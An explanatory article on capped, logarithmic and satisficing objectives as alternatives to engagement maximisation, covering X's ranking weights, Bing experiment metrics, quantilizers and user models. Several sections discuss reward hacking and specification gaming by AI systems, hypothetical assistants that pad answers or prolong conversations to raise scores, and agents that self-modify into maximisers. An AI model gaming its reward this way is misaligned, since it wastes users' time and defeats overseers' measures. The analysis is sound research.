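# Bounded and saturating objectives as alternatives to maximising engagement

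## What a bounded objective is, and what it would replace

In a search engine, social feed or chat assistant, an objective is the quantity used to decide which of two outcomes is better. Engineers may build it into the software, managers may set it as a target, and often both happen at once with different quantities. Many common objectives measure activity, such as clicks, queries, messages or minutes, and have no natural maximum. A second hour on a feed adds as much to the total as the first. A bounded objective has a maximum, so once a person who wanted a train time has it, nothing further in that session can raise the score.

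The activity measures are usually called engagement. *Beyond Engagement*, an account by the non-profit Partnership on AI of a 2020 workshop on recommender systems (the software that picks what appears in a feed), describes their origin. Early designers asked users for ratings, but it was hard to get people to rate everything they read, so the designers turned to behaviour that the software could record without asking. Designers now add up clicks, comments and watch time, weighting each by how strong a sign of value it seems to be.

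Platforms have a decent commercial reason to rank by predicted engagement. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and found strong evidence that it brings people back more than a roughly chronological feed does. Any replacement therefore has to compete with something that works, at least by the companies' own standards. The complaint against engagement is that people can click on content that doesn't benefit them, such as clickbait.

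### Five places where an objective acts

The claim that a platform "maximises" something is ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which it could be true, from the goals of a whole company down to the weights in a ranking formula. Merging their levels of company and team goals, and adding model training and interface design, gives five places where a platform could be maximising something.

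A training reward acts earliest, before anyone uses the product. In reinforcement learning, a program produces an action or an answer, receives a number for it, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The finished product keeps the learned behaviour but no longer uses the reward.

Software applies a ranking score whenever it assembles a page. The code that X (2026) released in May for its social network's "For You" feed predicts how likely the reader is to like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products, and after some adjustments puts the posts with the highest totals on top. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* listed weights of 0.5 for a predicted like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

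Live experiments need their own criterion for deciding which version of a product is better. A company shows one version to a random group of users and another to a second group, then compares the two on a measure that *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) calls the overall evaluation criterion. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) explains that this measure has to move within the couple of weeks that an experiment lasts and still predict what the company wants in the long run. Query counts fail this test for a search engine because worse results force people to search again. A faulty ranking experiment at Microsoft's Bing raised queries this way.

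Managers answer for company goals over months or years, and outsiders mostly learn of these goals in court. At a California trial in February 2026 over social media addiction, a plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors Meta "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disputed the lawyer's account of such benchmarks. He also testified that increasing time on Instagram was not Meta's goal, according to Semafor's *Meta CEO testifies in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The lawyer had emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed for double-digit rises in time spent. Zuckerberg replied that the company had since changed its approach, according to *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth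 Screen Addiction Trial*. In August, a Meta executive told a Tennessee jury that Instagram does not optimise for time spent because doing so would make its advertising less lucrative, MLex (2026) reported.

Some of this conflict is real, and some may come from people describing different parts of the system. A feed can rank posts by predicted replies, with no term for time spent, while the company launches only changes that increased time spent. Denying that the algorithm maximises time spent therefore does not rule it out as a company goal, and a milestone in a planning document does not show what the ranking formula contains.

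The last place to set a bound is the interface, through a limit such as a daily allowance or a prompt to take a break. This leaves every score unchanged and stops or interrupts use. If the limit is optional, its effect depends largely on whether people switch it on. Platform staff at the Partnership on AI workshop estimated that one or two percent of users adjust any recommendation control. Those controls were for content rather than time, so the figure only suggests that few people may switch on an optional time limit.

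### The forms and their formulas

If x is the amount of use in one session, measured in seconds, queries or messages, the simplest engagement objective is x itself. More elaborate ones are weighted sums of several such counts. Under all of them, more use always adds to the score.

A cap replaces x with min(x, c), the smaller of x and a fixed ceiling c, so any amount above c adds nothing. Caps are already common in experiment analysis, where they help analysts detect smaller changes, a purpose that has little to do with users' welfare. Dmitriev and Wu (2016) note in *Measuring Metrics*, a paper about the measures used at Bing, that capping revenue per user at $10 lets analysts detect changes 30% smaller with the same number of users, because a few extreme values no longer dominate the average.

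A diminishing-returns objective makes each further unit worth less than the one before. The standard example is log(1 + x), with the natural logarithm. It flattens quickly but never stops rising, so it is not bounded. If x is session length in seconds, a 90-second session scores about 4.5, and a session of two hours and eighteen minutes scores twice that. Bounded objectives do, loosely, have diminishing returns. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), which concerns AI systems that repeatedly revise their own code, makes the comparison with an exam marked out of a hundred. If quality can never exceed 1, all the improvements a system ever makes must add up to a finite total, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. The paper calls this strict diminishing returns, which is a little too strong, because the ceiling guarantees only that large improvements run out, and a small improvement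 can still come before a larger one.

A satisficing target gives 1 if x reaches a threshold a and 0 otherwise, so all outcomes above the threshold score the same. The term "satisficing" goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises his argument from the 1950s that agents in complex surroundings cannot find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough given their aspirations and constraints. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for AI developers to adopt the idea, but with several thresholds at once, where a surplus on one cannot make up for a shortfall on another. The score is then 1 only if every x_k reaches its own a_k.

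X's feed shows how small a code change separates these forms. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a personal blog that used AI to help examine the August release, the ranking formula contains a bounded yes-or-no term for whether the reader will linger on a post and an open-ended term for how many seconds. The yes-or-no term had a weight of zero, while each predicted second had a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds contributed as much as a like predicted with certainty.

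The remaining two forms change what is measured. Task success is 1 if the user got what they came for and 0 if not. Nobody can observe this directly at scale, so companies use proxies. In a simple one given by Dmitriev and Wu, a query succeeds if the user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds. They also list its failures. For example, someone who searches for the time in Rome and reads it off the results page has succeeded without clicking. Search researchers call this good abandonment, but the formula counts it as a failure, so a team that added instant answers to the results page would see its measured success rate fall.

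Time to success, T, is the time from the start of the search until the user has what they wanted, and lower is better. As a score it is −T, which cannot exceed zero. It needs to be paired with a check that the user succeeded, because a user who gives up also stops quickly. Kohavi and colleagues make the same requirement for a closely related measure, the number of queries per task, which they would minimise only on the condition that the user completes the task.

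### Two systems and one fact

Suppose a user needs one fact. System A supplies it after one query and 20 seconds, while System B takes three queries and 90 seconds. Both answers are correct, and the user leaves satisfied either way.

| Measure | System A | System B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 | 3 | B |
| Seconds | 20 | 90 | B |
| Seconds, capped at 30 | 20 | 30 | B |
| log(1 + seconds) | 3.0 | 4.5 | B |
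| Task success | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Time to success (less is better) | 20 | 90 | A |

Almost anyone would rather use system A, but only the last row ranks it first. The cap and the logarithm fail because neither ever falls as x rises, so they can never reverse the order set by x. A cap can at most produce a tie, which happens here if the ceiling is 20 seconds or lower.

The cap and the logarithm are still useful. The cap cuts B's lead from 70 points to 10, so if the company adds a measure of answer quality to the same score, quality will decide more of the close cases. The logarithm shifts the incentive away from the heaviest users, because stretching one person's session from 90 seconds to 180 adds about 0.69, as does the first second from somebody who would otherwise not have come. But both still encourage more use, though less strongly.

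Task success removes that pressure without replacing it, so a company that measured only success could fill B's extra 70 seconds with advertisements and lose no points. The effect of a satisficing target depends on what the threshold applies to. "At least 60 seconds of use" favours system B and "an answer within 60 seconds" favours system A, though the two formulas have the same shape and the same ceiling. Bounding a measure therefore doesn't make it the right one, and in this example choosing the right measure matters more.

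Time to success is not always the right measure either. Dmitriev and Wu mention people who search for "new movies" and browse without looking for any one answer. For these people, a shorter visit is no better and may be worse.

### Within a session and across sessions

A bound also needs a unit. The definitions so far concern one need, one task or one session, and an objective can have a ceiling there while the total over a month has none. The clearest case comes from search. Kohavi and colleagues split Bing's monthly queries into a product:

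queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session here begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users cannot help to choose a winner, because the experiment's design fixes how many are in each group. The proposal is to reduce queries per session, as long as people still finish their tasks, and to increase sessions per user, on the reasoning that satisfied people return. This objective is bounded within a session but not across sessions. OpenAI described a similar approach for ChatGPT in a 2025 statement, setting aside time spent but still tracking whether people return.

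How much the missing outer bound matters depends on the product. Dmitriev and Wu reason that a person's need for web search is more or less constant, so extra sessions at Bing mostly mean fewer at a rival. If they are right, that need limits the number of sessions even though the formula does not. A similar limit is much less obvious for a video feed or a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend or partner), where the habit of returning may be what worries people. Even in search, counting sessions can mislead. Someone who leaves with half an answer and comes back 40 minutes later for the rest has had one need but two sessions. Kohavi and colleagues say they would count tasks instead if they had a good way to identify them.

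Some standard growth figures are already bounded per person. A monthly active user, for example, is someone with at least one session in the month. This is a satisficing target with a threshold of one session, since a person counts once whether they visit twice or two hundred times. Few critics of engagement would be reassured by this, because a company can still try to raise the figure by pestering people who have stopped visiting.

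### Deployment and gaming

Two questions remain for any of these objectives: has a company deployed it, and has anyone gamed it?

An objective counts as deployed if it decided something in a product that people use, in at least one of the five places. Sometimes a source confirms deployment but omits details needed to assess the objective. Dmitriev and Wu report that the Bing measures that agree best with expert judgements of user benefit rely on a notion of success, but they don't define it because the definition is proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't check how the success measure might go wrong.

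Gaming means raising the score without delivering what the score stands for. A company, its staff, the people who supply its content, and a model in training can all do it. On X, for example, some accounts write posts only to get replies, because replies carry a high weight in the feed's ranking. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a private user's reading of a later release, Mick says that X now labels such posts and that the label cancels their credit for predicted replies, though he could not confirm from the public code that the cancellation was switched on.

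A bounded score can still have this problem, even though it limits how much there is to gain. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a bounded training reward on a simulated agent that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Alongside the reward for finishing, the agent had three artificial needs, each starting at 0.5. Its discomfort D was the sum of their squares, initially 0.75. At each step, the agent received a reward equal to the drop in D. Over an episode, these rewards added up to the starting discomfort minus the final discomfort, so the agent could never get more than 0.75 from its needs. Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset the needs to zero without helping with the task. Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

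On all 200 sampled layouts, some way of finishing the task scored higher than the 0.75 ceiling for not finishing, so the reward did not favour giving up. The best routes found used the reset once or twice and then went on to the goal. The learning algorithm did not find these routes, and its final behaviour stayed close to random, which looks more like a failure to learn than a clever exploit. A single-author preprint about toy grids is also little direct evidence about chatbots or feeds. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a ceiling is enough protection. In the key-and-door task, a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored success in every run.

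## What theory says about capping or flattening a reward

Theorists usually assume an optimiser, meaning any process that reliably finds the highest-scoring option open to it. A training algorithm, a ranking system or a product team with a target can each be treated as one. The assumption rules out failures of learning, such as the one in Metoyer's key-and-door test, so anything that goes wrong must come from the objective. This makes it easier to see what a bound changes.

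### A worked example

Suppose a chat assistant's reward is usefulness plus padding, where padding is anything that raises the score without helping the user. A unit of usefulness takes 2 units of effort, a unit of padding takes 1, and 10 units of effort are available. If u and p are the amounts of usefulness and padding, the optimiser maximises u + p subject to 2u + p ≤ 10. A unit of effort adds half a point to the reward if spent on usefulness and a whole point if spent on padding, so the optimiser puts all the effort into padding. The reward is 10 and the user gets nothing. Putting all the effort into usefulness would have given the user 5 units of usefulness but earned a reward of only 5.

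Capping the reward at 4 makes the score min(u + p, 4). Four units of padding reach the cap for 4 units of effort, and four units of usefulness reach it for 8. Both are within the available effort and score the same. With even a slight penalty on effort, the optimiser produces 4 units of padding and no usefulness. Without that penalty, it could equally produce as many as 10 units of padding. The cap limits the reward from gaming, but gaming still takes the least effort to reach the maximum score.

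A higher cap can be worse. The budget allows at most 5 units of usefulness, so honest work alone cannot reach a cap of 6, and any mix that reaches it contains at least 2 units of padding.

The effect of a cap also depends on the unit it applies to. Suppose the reward is capped at 4 per session, and an optimiser with 10 units of effort to spend on padding can choose the number of sessions. It splits the padding 4 + 4 + 2 over three sessions and earns 10, as it would without a cap. If opening each session takes 1 unit of effort, it fills two sessions and earns 8. Splitting stops increasing the reward only when opening a session takes 3 units or more. An assistant does not choose how often people come back, but it can give them a reason to return by leaving part of a question unanswered, and the company can prompt them with a notification.

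Flattening the total with a logarithm changes nothing here, because log(1 + u + p) rises whenever u + p does. Applying the logarithm to each session separately makes splitting even more attractive: one session with 10 units of padding scores 2.4, while ten sessions with one unit each score 6.9 in total. The result is better if the company flattens usefulness and padding separately and adds them, as log(1 + u) + log(1 + p). The highest-scoring mix is then 2.25 units of usefulness and 5.5 of padding, because the first units of usefulness are worth more than the later units of padding. But this requires measuring the two separately, and a company that could do that would be better off dropping padding from the reward. Separate flattening makes more sense for a company that has several measures and doesn't know which of them measures padding.

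### Other ways to game a bounded target

The optimiser reaches the cap of 4 with 6 units of effort left. If the reward also contains an uncapped term for advertisements shown, the optimiser puts the remaining effort into showing advertisements. If the uncapped term is usefulness instead, so that the reward is u + min(p, 4), the optimiser produces 4 units of padding and then 3 of usefulness. The best effect of a cap is that it frees effort for something else, and whether the user gains depends on what then adds the most reward per unit of effort.

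A person or system also has to judge whether the threshold was met, and influencing that judgement may be easier than doing the work. An assistant scored on whether users say their problem is solved could learn to sound conclusive. Staff can similarly meet a target by closing cases early or choosing easy ones.

Another problem is that an optimiser that cannot be certain it has met its target can always try to become more certain. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical agent that has built its assigned 32 paperclips. The agent could test them repeatedly, with steeply diminishing benefits. Unless some other action has higher expected value, it keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

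The same reasoning applies to a chat assistant that gets 1 point for a solved problem. Suppose it is 90% sure that it has solved the problem, and each further question to the user halves the remaining doubt. The first question adds 0.05 points to the expected reward, the second 0.025 and the third 0.0125. Without a penalty for messages, another question always raises the expected reward, so rewarding task success ends up prolonging the conversation even though the reward is capped at 1 point. With a penalty of 0.02 points per message, the assistant asks two questions and stops.

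Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, raised a worry about much more capable agents that can rewrite themselves or build other agents. If such an agent needs only to reach a certain level of expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability), one easy way is to turn itself into a maximiser, which by definition achieves at least as much expected utility as any alternative. Several commenters replied that an agent already above its threshold has no incentive to change. This is correct, but the agent also has no incentive not to change. Although a ranking formula can't rewrite itself, a product team can do something similar by meeting a modest target for returning users with a model trained to maximise watch time. The model keeps maximising watch time after the team has met its target.

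Another reply to Armstrong distinguishes capping the average from averaging capped results. An agent that must make an expected 9 paperclips can meet that target with a one in 10^100 chance of making 10^101. If the cap applies to the number of paperclips in each outcome before averaging, that gamble is almost worthless and making 9 is much better. Companies face the same problem when they set a target for average use. If one user in a hundred stays for 1,000 minutes and the rest leave at once, the average is 10 minutes, which meets a target of 10. If the company counts at most 10 minutes per person, the average is 0.1 minutes.

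### Optimising an incomplete measure

With padding, the reward includes something worthless. Rewards also leave out things that matter, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this becomes harmful. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The machine's objective, called the proxy, covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point, getting more of one means having less of another.

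Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If any of a missing attribute were left, the machine could trade it for a little more of an attribute the proxy includes.

That need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible value may be tolerable. The second theorem covers a case where it is not, in which changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. For any level of utility, the machine then eventually pushes the person's utility below it, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing, and for every method that fully optimises it.

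Both theorems apply only to strictly increasing functions. A logarithm is strictly increasing, so the theorems still apply to a proxy flattened this way. They also apply to a score such as x/(1 + x), which is strictly increasing even though it never exceeds 1. A hard cap is flat above the ceiling, so the theorems don't cover it and no longer guarantee a bad outcome, but a bad outcome is still possible.

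Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content feed. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the machine optimises the proxy, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls.

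The example does not include a cap, but one is easy to add. Suppose no attribute can go below zero, and a feed starts with scores of 1 on revenue, 1 on engagement quality and 7 on each of the other two attributes, for a total of 16. Without a cap, the machine ends at about 7.1 on both counted attributes and zero on the other two, for a total of 14.1. With a cap, it stops once the counted attributes add up to 10. If it raises them evenly, and reduces the other two evenly and no more than necessary, it finishes at 5 on all four, for a total of 20, the highest possible.

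This result favours caps, but it depends heavily on the details. With the cap at 14 instead of 10, the same path ends at 7, 7, 1 and 1, which is no better than the start. A machine could also satisfy the cap of 10 with 5, 5, 0 and 0, which totals 10 and is worse than having no cap. The cap helped by stopping a gradual change at the right moment, and choosing that moment required knowing the answer in advance.

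The paper proposes two remedies, neither of which is a cap. One is to hold the missing attributes fixed, which is hard if nobody can list them. The other is for a person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. With the right choice of attributes, this guarantees improvement as long as the machine moves slowly and does not waste resources. A company could use a cap similarly, stopping optimisation when it reaches the cap and reviewing the measure before allowing more.

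### The case for avoiding extremes

The best argument for bounding a reward is that a measure tends to be most reliable in familiar cases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a high proxy reward goes along with real quality early in training, but stops doing so as the model moves into unfamiliar cases, where superficial features that used to accompany quality dominate the score. If the reward stops rising before that point, training pushes the model toward those cases less.

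*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation pressure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper treats a score as the true value plus an error. If extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and selecting harder for the score stops improving the true value.

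Current models exploit faulty scores. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which unintended actions can earn a high score. Every model tested took such actions at non-negligible rates in most of the settings. Reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised the rate substantially, but a larger budget for that training had only a weak effect. These results are stronger evidence for the worry about optimisation pressure than for caps as the remedy.

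*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small numerical example to show how a proxy can look good but fail when optimised strongly. A model can give three outputs to a prompt. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant score. The third output is rare but does very well on the irrelevant score.

| Output | Frequency before optimisation | True acceptability | Reward |
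|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Average acceptability drops from 0.74 before optimisation to 0.4 after it, because a maximiser always picks the third output. The reward seems sound before optimisation because it ranks the first output above the second and the third rarely appears.

Suppose instead that a satisficing target treats any reward of at least 0.60 as good enough. The first and third outputs qualify. If the model keeps producing them in their original proportions, the third makes up about 4% of outputs and average acceptability rises to 0.88, which is better than either the original model or the maximiser.

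The target does not determine which of the outputs that meet the threshold the model should choose. The third output meets it too, so a model that always chose that output would still score full marks. The gain came from the tie-breaking rule, which kept the model close to its previous behaviour.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor turned that tie-breaking rule into a general proposal, the quantilizer, in 2016. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups it with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work as research on limiting optimisation power. A quantilizer starts from a baseline, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each is. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the baseline's relative frequencies. With q = 1 it imitates the baseline. As q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser, though only over actions in the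 baseline.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the baseline. In the three-output example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose the third output at most 20% of the time, and average acceptability would be 0.80. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the corresponding bound on harm. Even if no one knows what the proxy got wrong, the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from relying on the baseline, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times.

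Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the assumptions more exactly. True performance is the measured reward plus a hidden part. If the hidden part can only subtract, and on average subtracts no more than k under the baseline, then

expected performance ≥ expected measured reward − k/q

where both expectations are for the quantilizer. Among strategies that stay within the baseline's range of actions, none offers a better guarantee in this setting.

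The guarantee fails if the hidden part can be positive without limit. Suppose half of the baseline's actions carry a hidden benefit of 100 and half carry a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, so the baseline looks safe, but the harmful half may score highest on the proxy. Carey shows that if the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper limit, either plain imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee than anything in between. So quantilizers are much better suited to proxies that overrate bad behaviour than to proxies that overlook benefits.

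Carey also tested the idea in three simulated games with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a pinball game, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning agents earned high measured rewards in all three games but did badly by the true standard. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than those agents. A quantilizer using the top 1% of play also substantially beat simple imitation of the human players in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee covered only pinball, which wasn't the game where quantilizers did best.

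Repeated decisions are another weakness, as MIRI acknowledges. If each decision can make an action ten times as likely, a particular sequence of three actions can become a thousand times as likely. A long conversation contains many such decisions. Caps per session have a similar problem, because limiting each session does not limit the total.

It is also not obvious how to train a quantilizer. In a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a researcher who co-wrote a rival proposal calls this an open problem. That proposal would give AI systems diminishing marginal utility, which has the practical advantage of being compatible with ordinary maximisation. A rough approximation is easy to run, however, by drawing a hundred answers from an existing model, scoring them, and choosing at random among the best ten. The results depend heavily on the quality of that model,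 so a model that already pads its answers is a poor baseline.

### When good enough is cheaper to learn

Research on bandit problems supports thresholds for a reason unrelated to gaming. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know, such as several versions of a page. The usual measure of failure is regret, which adds up the gap at each step between the best option's average reward and the chosen option's. Satisficing regret counts only shortfalls below a threshold S. It is the expected sum of max(S − r(X_t), 0) over all steps, where r(X_t) is the average reward of the option chosen at step t.

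A learner that maximises can never quite rule out that the option that looks second-best is really the best, so it has to keep trying it. Even if it learns efficiently, its regret (accumulated loss) grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) showed that a learner seeking only a good enough option can settle on one, and its expected regret can stay below a fixed level however long it runs.

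Feng, Ma and Zhu (2025), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, extended the result to problems with very many or even infinitely many options. Their method, SELECT, runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, then randomly picks one of the options that the algorithm tried. It tests this option a set number of times. SELECT keeps the option as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward stays at or above the threshold, and otherwise starts again with a longer search.

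If some option clears the threshold, SELECT's expected satisficing regret stays below a constant. For K options the bound is roughly K/Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where Δ is the gap between the best average reward and the threshold. The extended version of *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* proves that no method can do much better. If no option clears the threshold, SELECT performs about as well as the ordinary algorithm it uses, so setting an impossible target does little harm.

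The formula gives a bound ten times larger when the threshold is 0.01 below the best possible reward than when it is 0.1 below, so most of the benefit comes from accepting a reward clearly below the best. The experiments don't really test this trade-off. In one, Feng and colleagues used four options with average rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, and a threshold of 0.93. SELECT's satisficing regret levelled off and was lower than that of Thompson sampling, a standard maximising method. But only the best option exceeded 0.93, so a learner that settled correctly gave up no reward.

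For ordinary regret, a method whose average regret grows as slowly as possible must have a relatively high chance of an occasional very large loss. Feng and colleagues show that this trade-off is avoidable for satisficing regret. SELECT itself can suffer such losses, but a modified version keeps them rare, though with a somewhat larger constant.

All of this assumes the reward is correct. If a version of a page clears the threshold by padding, SELECT will probably keep it for good. The theory also assumes that average rewards don't change over time, and Feng and colleagues note that satisficing regret discourages exploration, which is a drawback for a product whose users' needs change.

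### Lost value and arbitrary thresholds

The main objection to bounds is that they give up value when the measure is good. If padding is removed from the worked example, so that the reward is usefulness alone, an uncapped optimiser produces 5 units. Under a cap of 4, it gets no extra reward for producing the fifth, so the user loses it. This hardly matters to someone checking a train time, because there is nothing more to gain. But a person comparing cancer treatments may benefit from every improvement in the answer, and a "good enough" target could leave them with a mediocre one.

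One reply is that stopping early can be the best choice once all the drawbacks of continuing are counted. In *How to think about satisficing*, Tucker (2016) distinguishes two reasons for taking less than the best. Somebody may aim at the best but stop short because of a competing consideration, or may reject a better option because the good enough one already provides what they want. Tucker argues that defenders of satisficing tend to justify only the first kind of stopping. If an assistant should stop because further reading takes up the user's time, the reward fails to count that time, and a cap is a crude substitute for counting it. If the user already has everything they wanted, a cap describes the need correctly.

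Thresholds are also hard to justify. In the examples above, moving the bar from 0.60 to 0.63 left only the worst output, and moving the cap on the feed from 10 to 14 eliminated the entire gain. *Take Goodhart Seriously* accepts that nobody can know in advance where a proxy breaks down. The paper reasonably treats this as a reason to have a limit, but the same ignorance makes it hard to choose one.

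Leaving a reward uncapped also involves an arbitrary choice. It treats every minute as equally valuable, which is usually less plausible than the assumption behind a cap. In some fields, people set workable thresholds based on what users need. Feng and colleagues cite cloud services that aim to answer at least 99% of requests within a set time, and shops that aim to have products in stock 90 to 95% of the time. These targets work partly because it is fairly easy to check whether a request was answered or a shelf was empty. It is much harder to check whether a conversation helped.

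When the company knows what harm the reward leaves out, penalising that harm is better than capping the total reward. In the worked example, the company could subtract a penalty d for each unit of padding. A unit of effort then earns 1 − d as padding and still earns 0.5 as usefulness. Once d exceeds 0.5, the optimiser puts its whole budget into usefulness and the user gets all 5 units, without the company having to choose a threshold. But the company must be able to detect padding. If half of the padding escapes detection and the optimiser can't distinguish that half, the penalty must exceed 1 to have the same effect. If the optimiser can, it produces only the kind that escapes detection.

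## Models of users whose need can be met

In the worked examples so far, users had no say in how long a session lasted. Economists and computer scientists have also built models in which users decide when to stop, sometimes badly, and in which their interest can run out. Researchers can use these models to calculate time spent and benefit separately, and to see when a company that measures only time will also increase benefit.

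### The impulsive self and the reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan consider a platform that wants only to make its users better off but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps or been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

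In their model, a user with two selves looks at a stream of items, such as videos. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Items are worth v on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Every item takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth W.

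The reflective self therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. But the user can leave only after an item that fails to hook the impulsive self, so the session overruns by an average of p/(1 − p) items, each costing W. This gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees the overrun and decides whether to open the app. If utility would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

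Suppose W is 1 and the platform can change its content in three ways.

| Content | p | q | v | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Hooks the impulsive self | 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Takes longer to give less | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |

All three changes double the session, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. The first doubles utility and the other two halve it. The last row is like looking up how to pair headphones with a phone and finding several poor tutorials instead of one good one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the most useful, it appeals more to the impulsive self than the most useful content does, or holds interest longer while giving less value per item, or both.

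Maximising engagement works well if neither problem is serious. When p is 0 and W is 1, utility is (v − 1) times the session length, so if all content is equally valuable, the longest session is best. A second theorem covers cases close to this one. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.1, v is always within 0.1 of 3, and the most useful content produces sessions of 4 items. Maximising session length then reduces the user's utility by at most 1.1 units out of about 8.

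The outcome is much worse if the platform can keep raising p. Starting from the first row of the table, raising p to 0.8 lengthens the session to 6 items and reduces the user's utility to zero. If p rises any further, the user quits altogether. Engagement therefore climbs steadily, peaks where the user gets nothing from the session, and then collapses.

Content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. If v = 3 + 2p, utility peaks at 5 with a session of 3 items, but the user doesn't quit until the session reaches about 9.5. A cap of 3 on average session length would remove the platform's reason to go further, but the platform can't tell from session lengths alone that 3 is the right cap. With a cap of 2, all four rows of the table score the same, so the platform has no reason to make the change that doubled utility.

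Users might correct the platform themselves by refusing what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies this with a related model, in which the reflective self decides whether to start an item and the impulsive self determines how long it lasts. Suppose a tempting item holds the user for 10 minutes and a more useful one for 4. An algorithm that maximises minutes does better with the useful item only if the user accepts the tempting one less than 40% of the time. Refusing means giving up whatever the tempting item was worth, and the reward comes later, so only users who look far enough ahead benefit. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead they must look.

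This is harder when users have different needs. In one of Shirali's examples, a chatbot that charges for each request has to work out whether it is serving a student, who may benefit from a long conversation, or an engineer, who wants a quick answer. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users have another reason to refuse recommendations, which is to stop the platform from shifting their opinions.

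### Satiation and departure

People also tire of particular things. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, extend the bandit problem so that an option loses value with repetition and recovers with rest. Each option has a satiation level s, which starts at zero. Leaving out random noise, it changes as follows:

next s = γ × (s + 1 if the platform has just shown the option, or s + 0 if not)

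The user's reward from an option is b − λs, where b is the option's value when fresh, s is the user's current satiation with it and λ is how strongly satiation lowers the reward. A further parameter, γ, sets how slowly satiation fades. With b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, playing the same song four times in a row gives rewards of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, or about 5.6 in total. Alternating it with a second song that has the same parameters gives 3, 3, 2.25 and 2.25, a total of 10.5. Liu and colleagues prove that cycling through the options is best when they are identical. When they differ, always playing the option with the highest immediate reward can be a mistake, because resting it may increase later rewards by more than the user gives up now.

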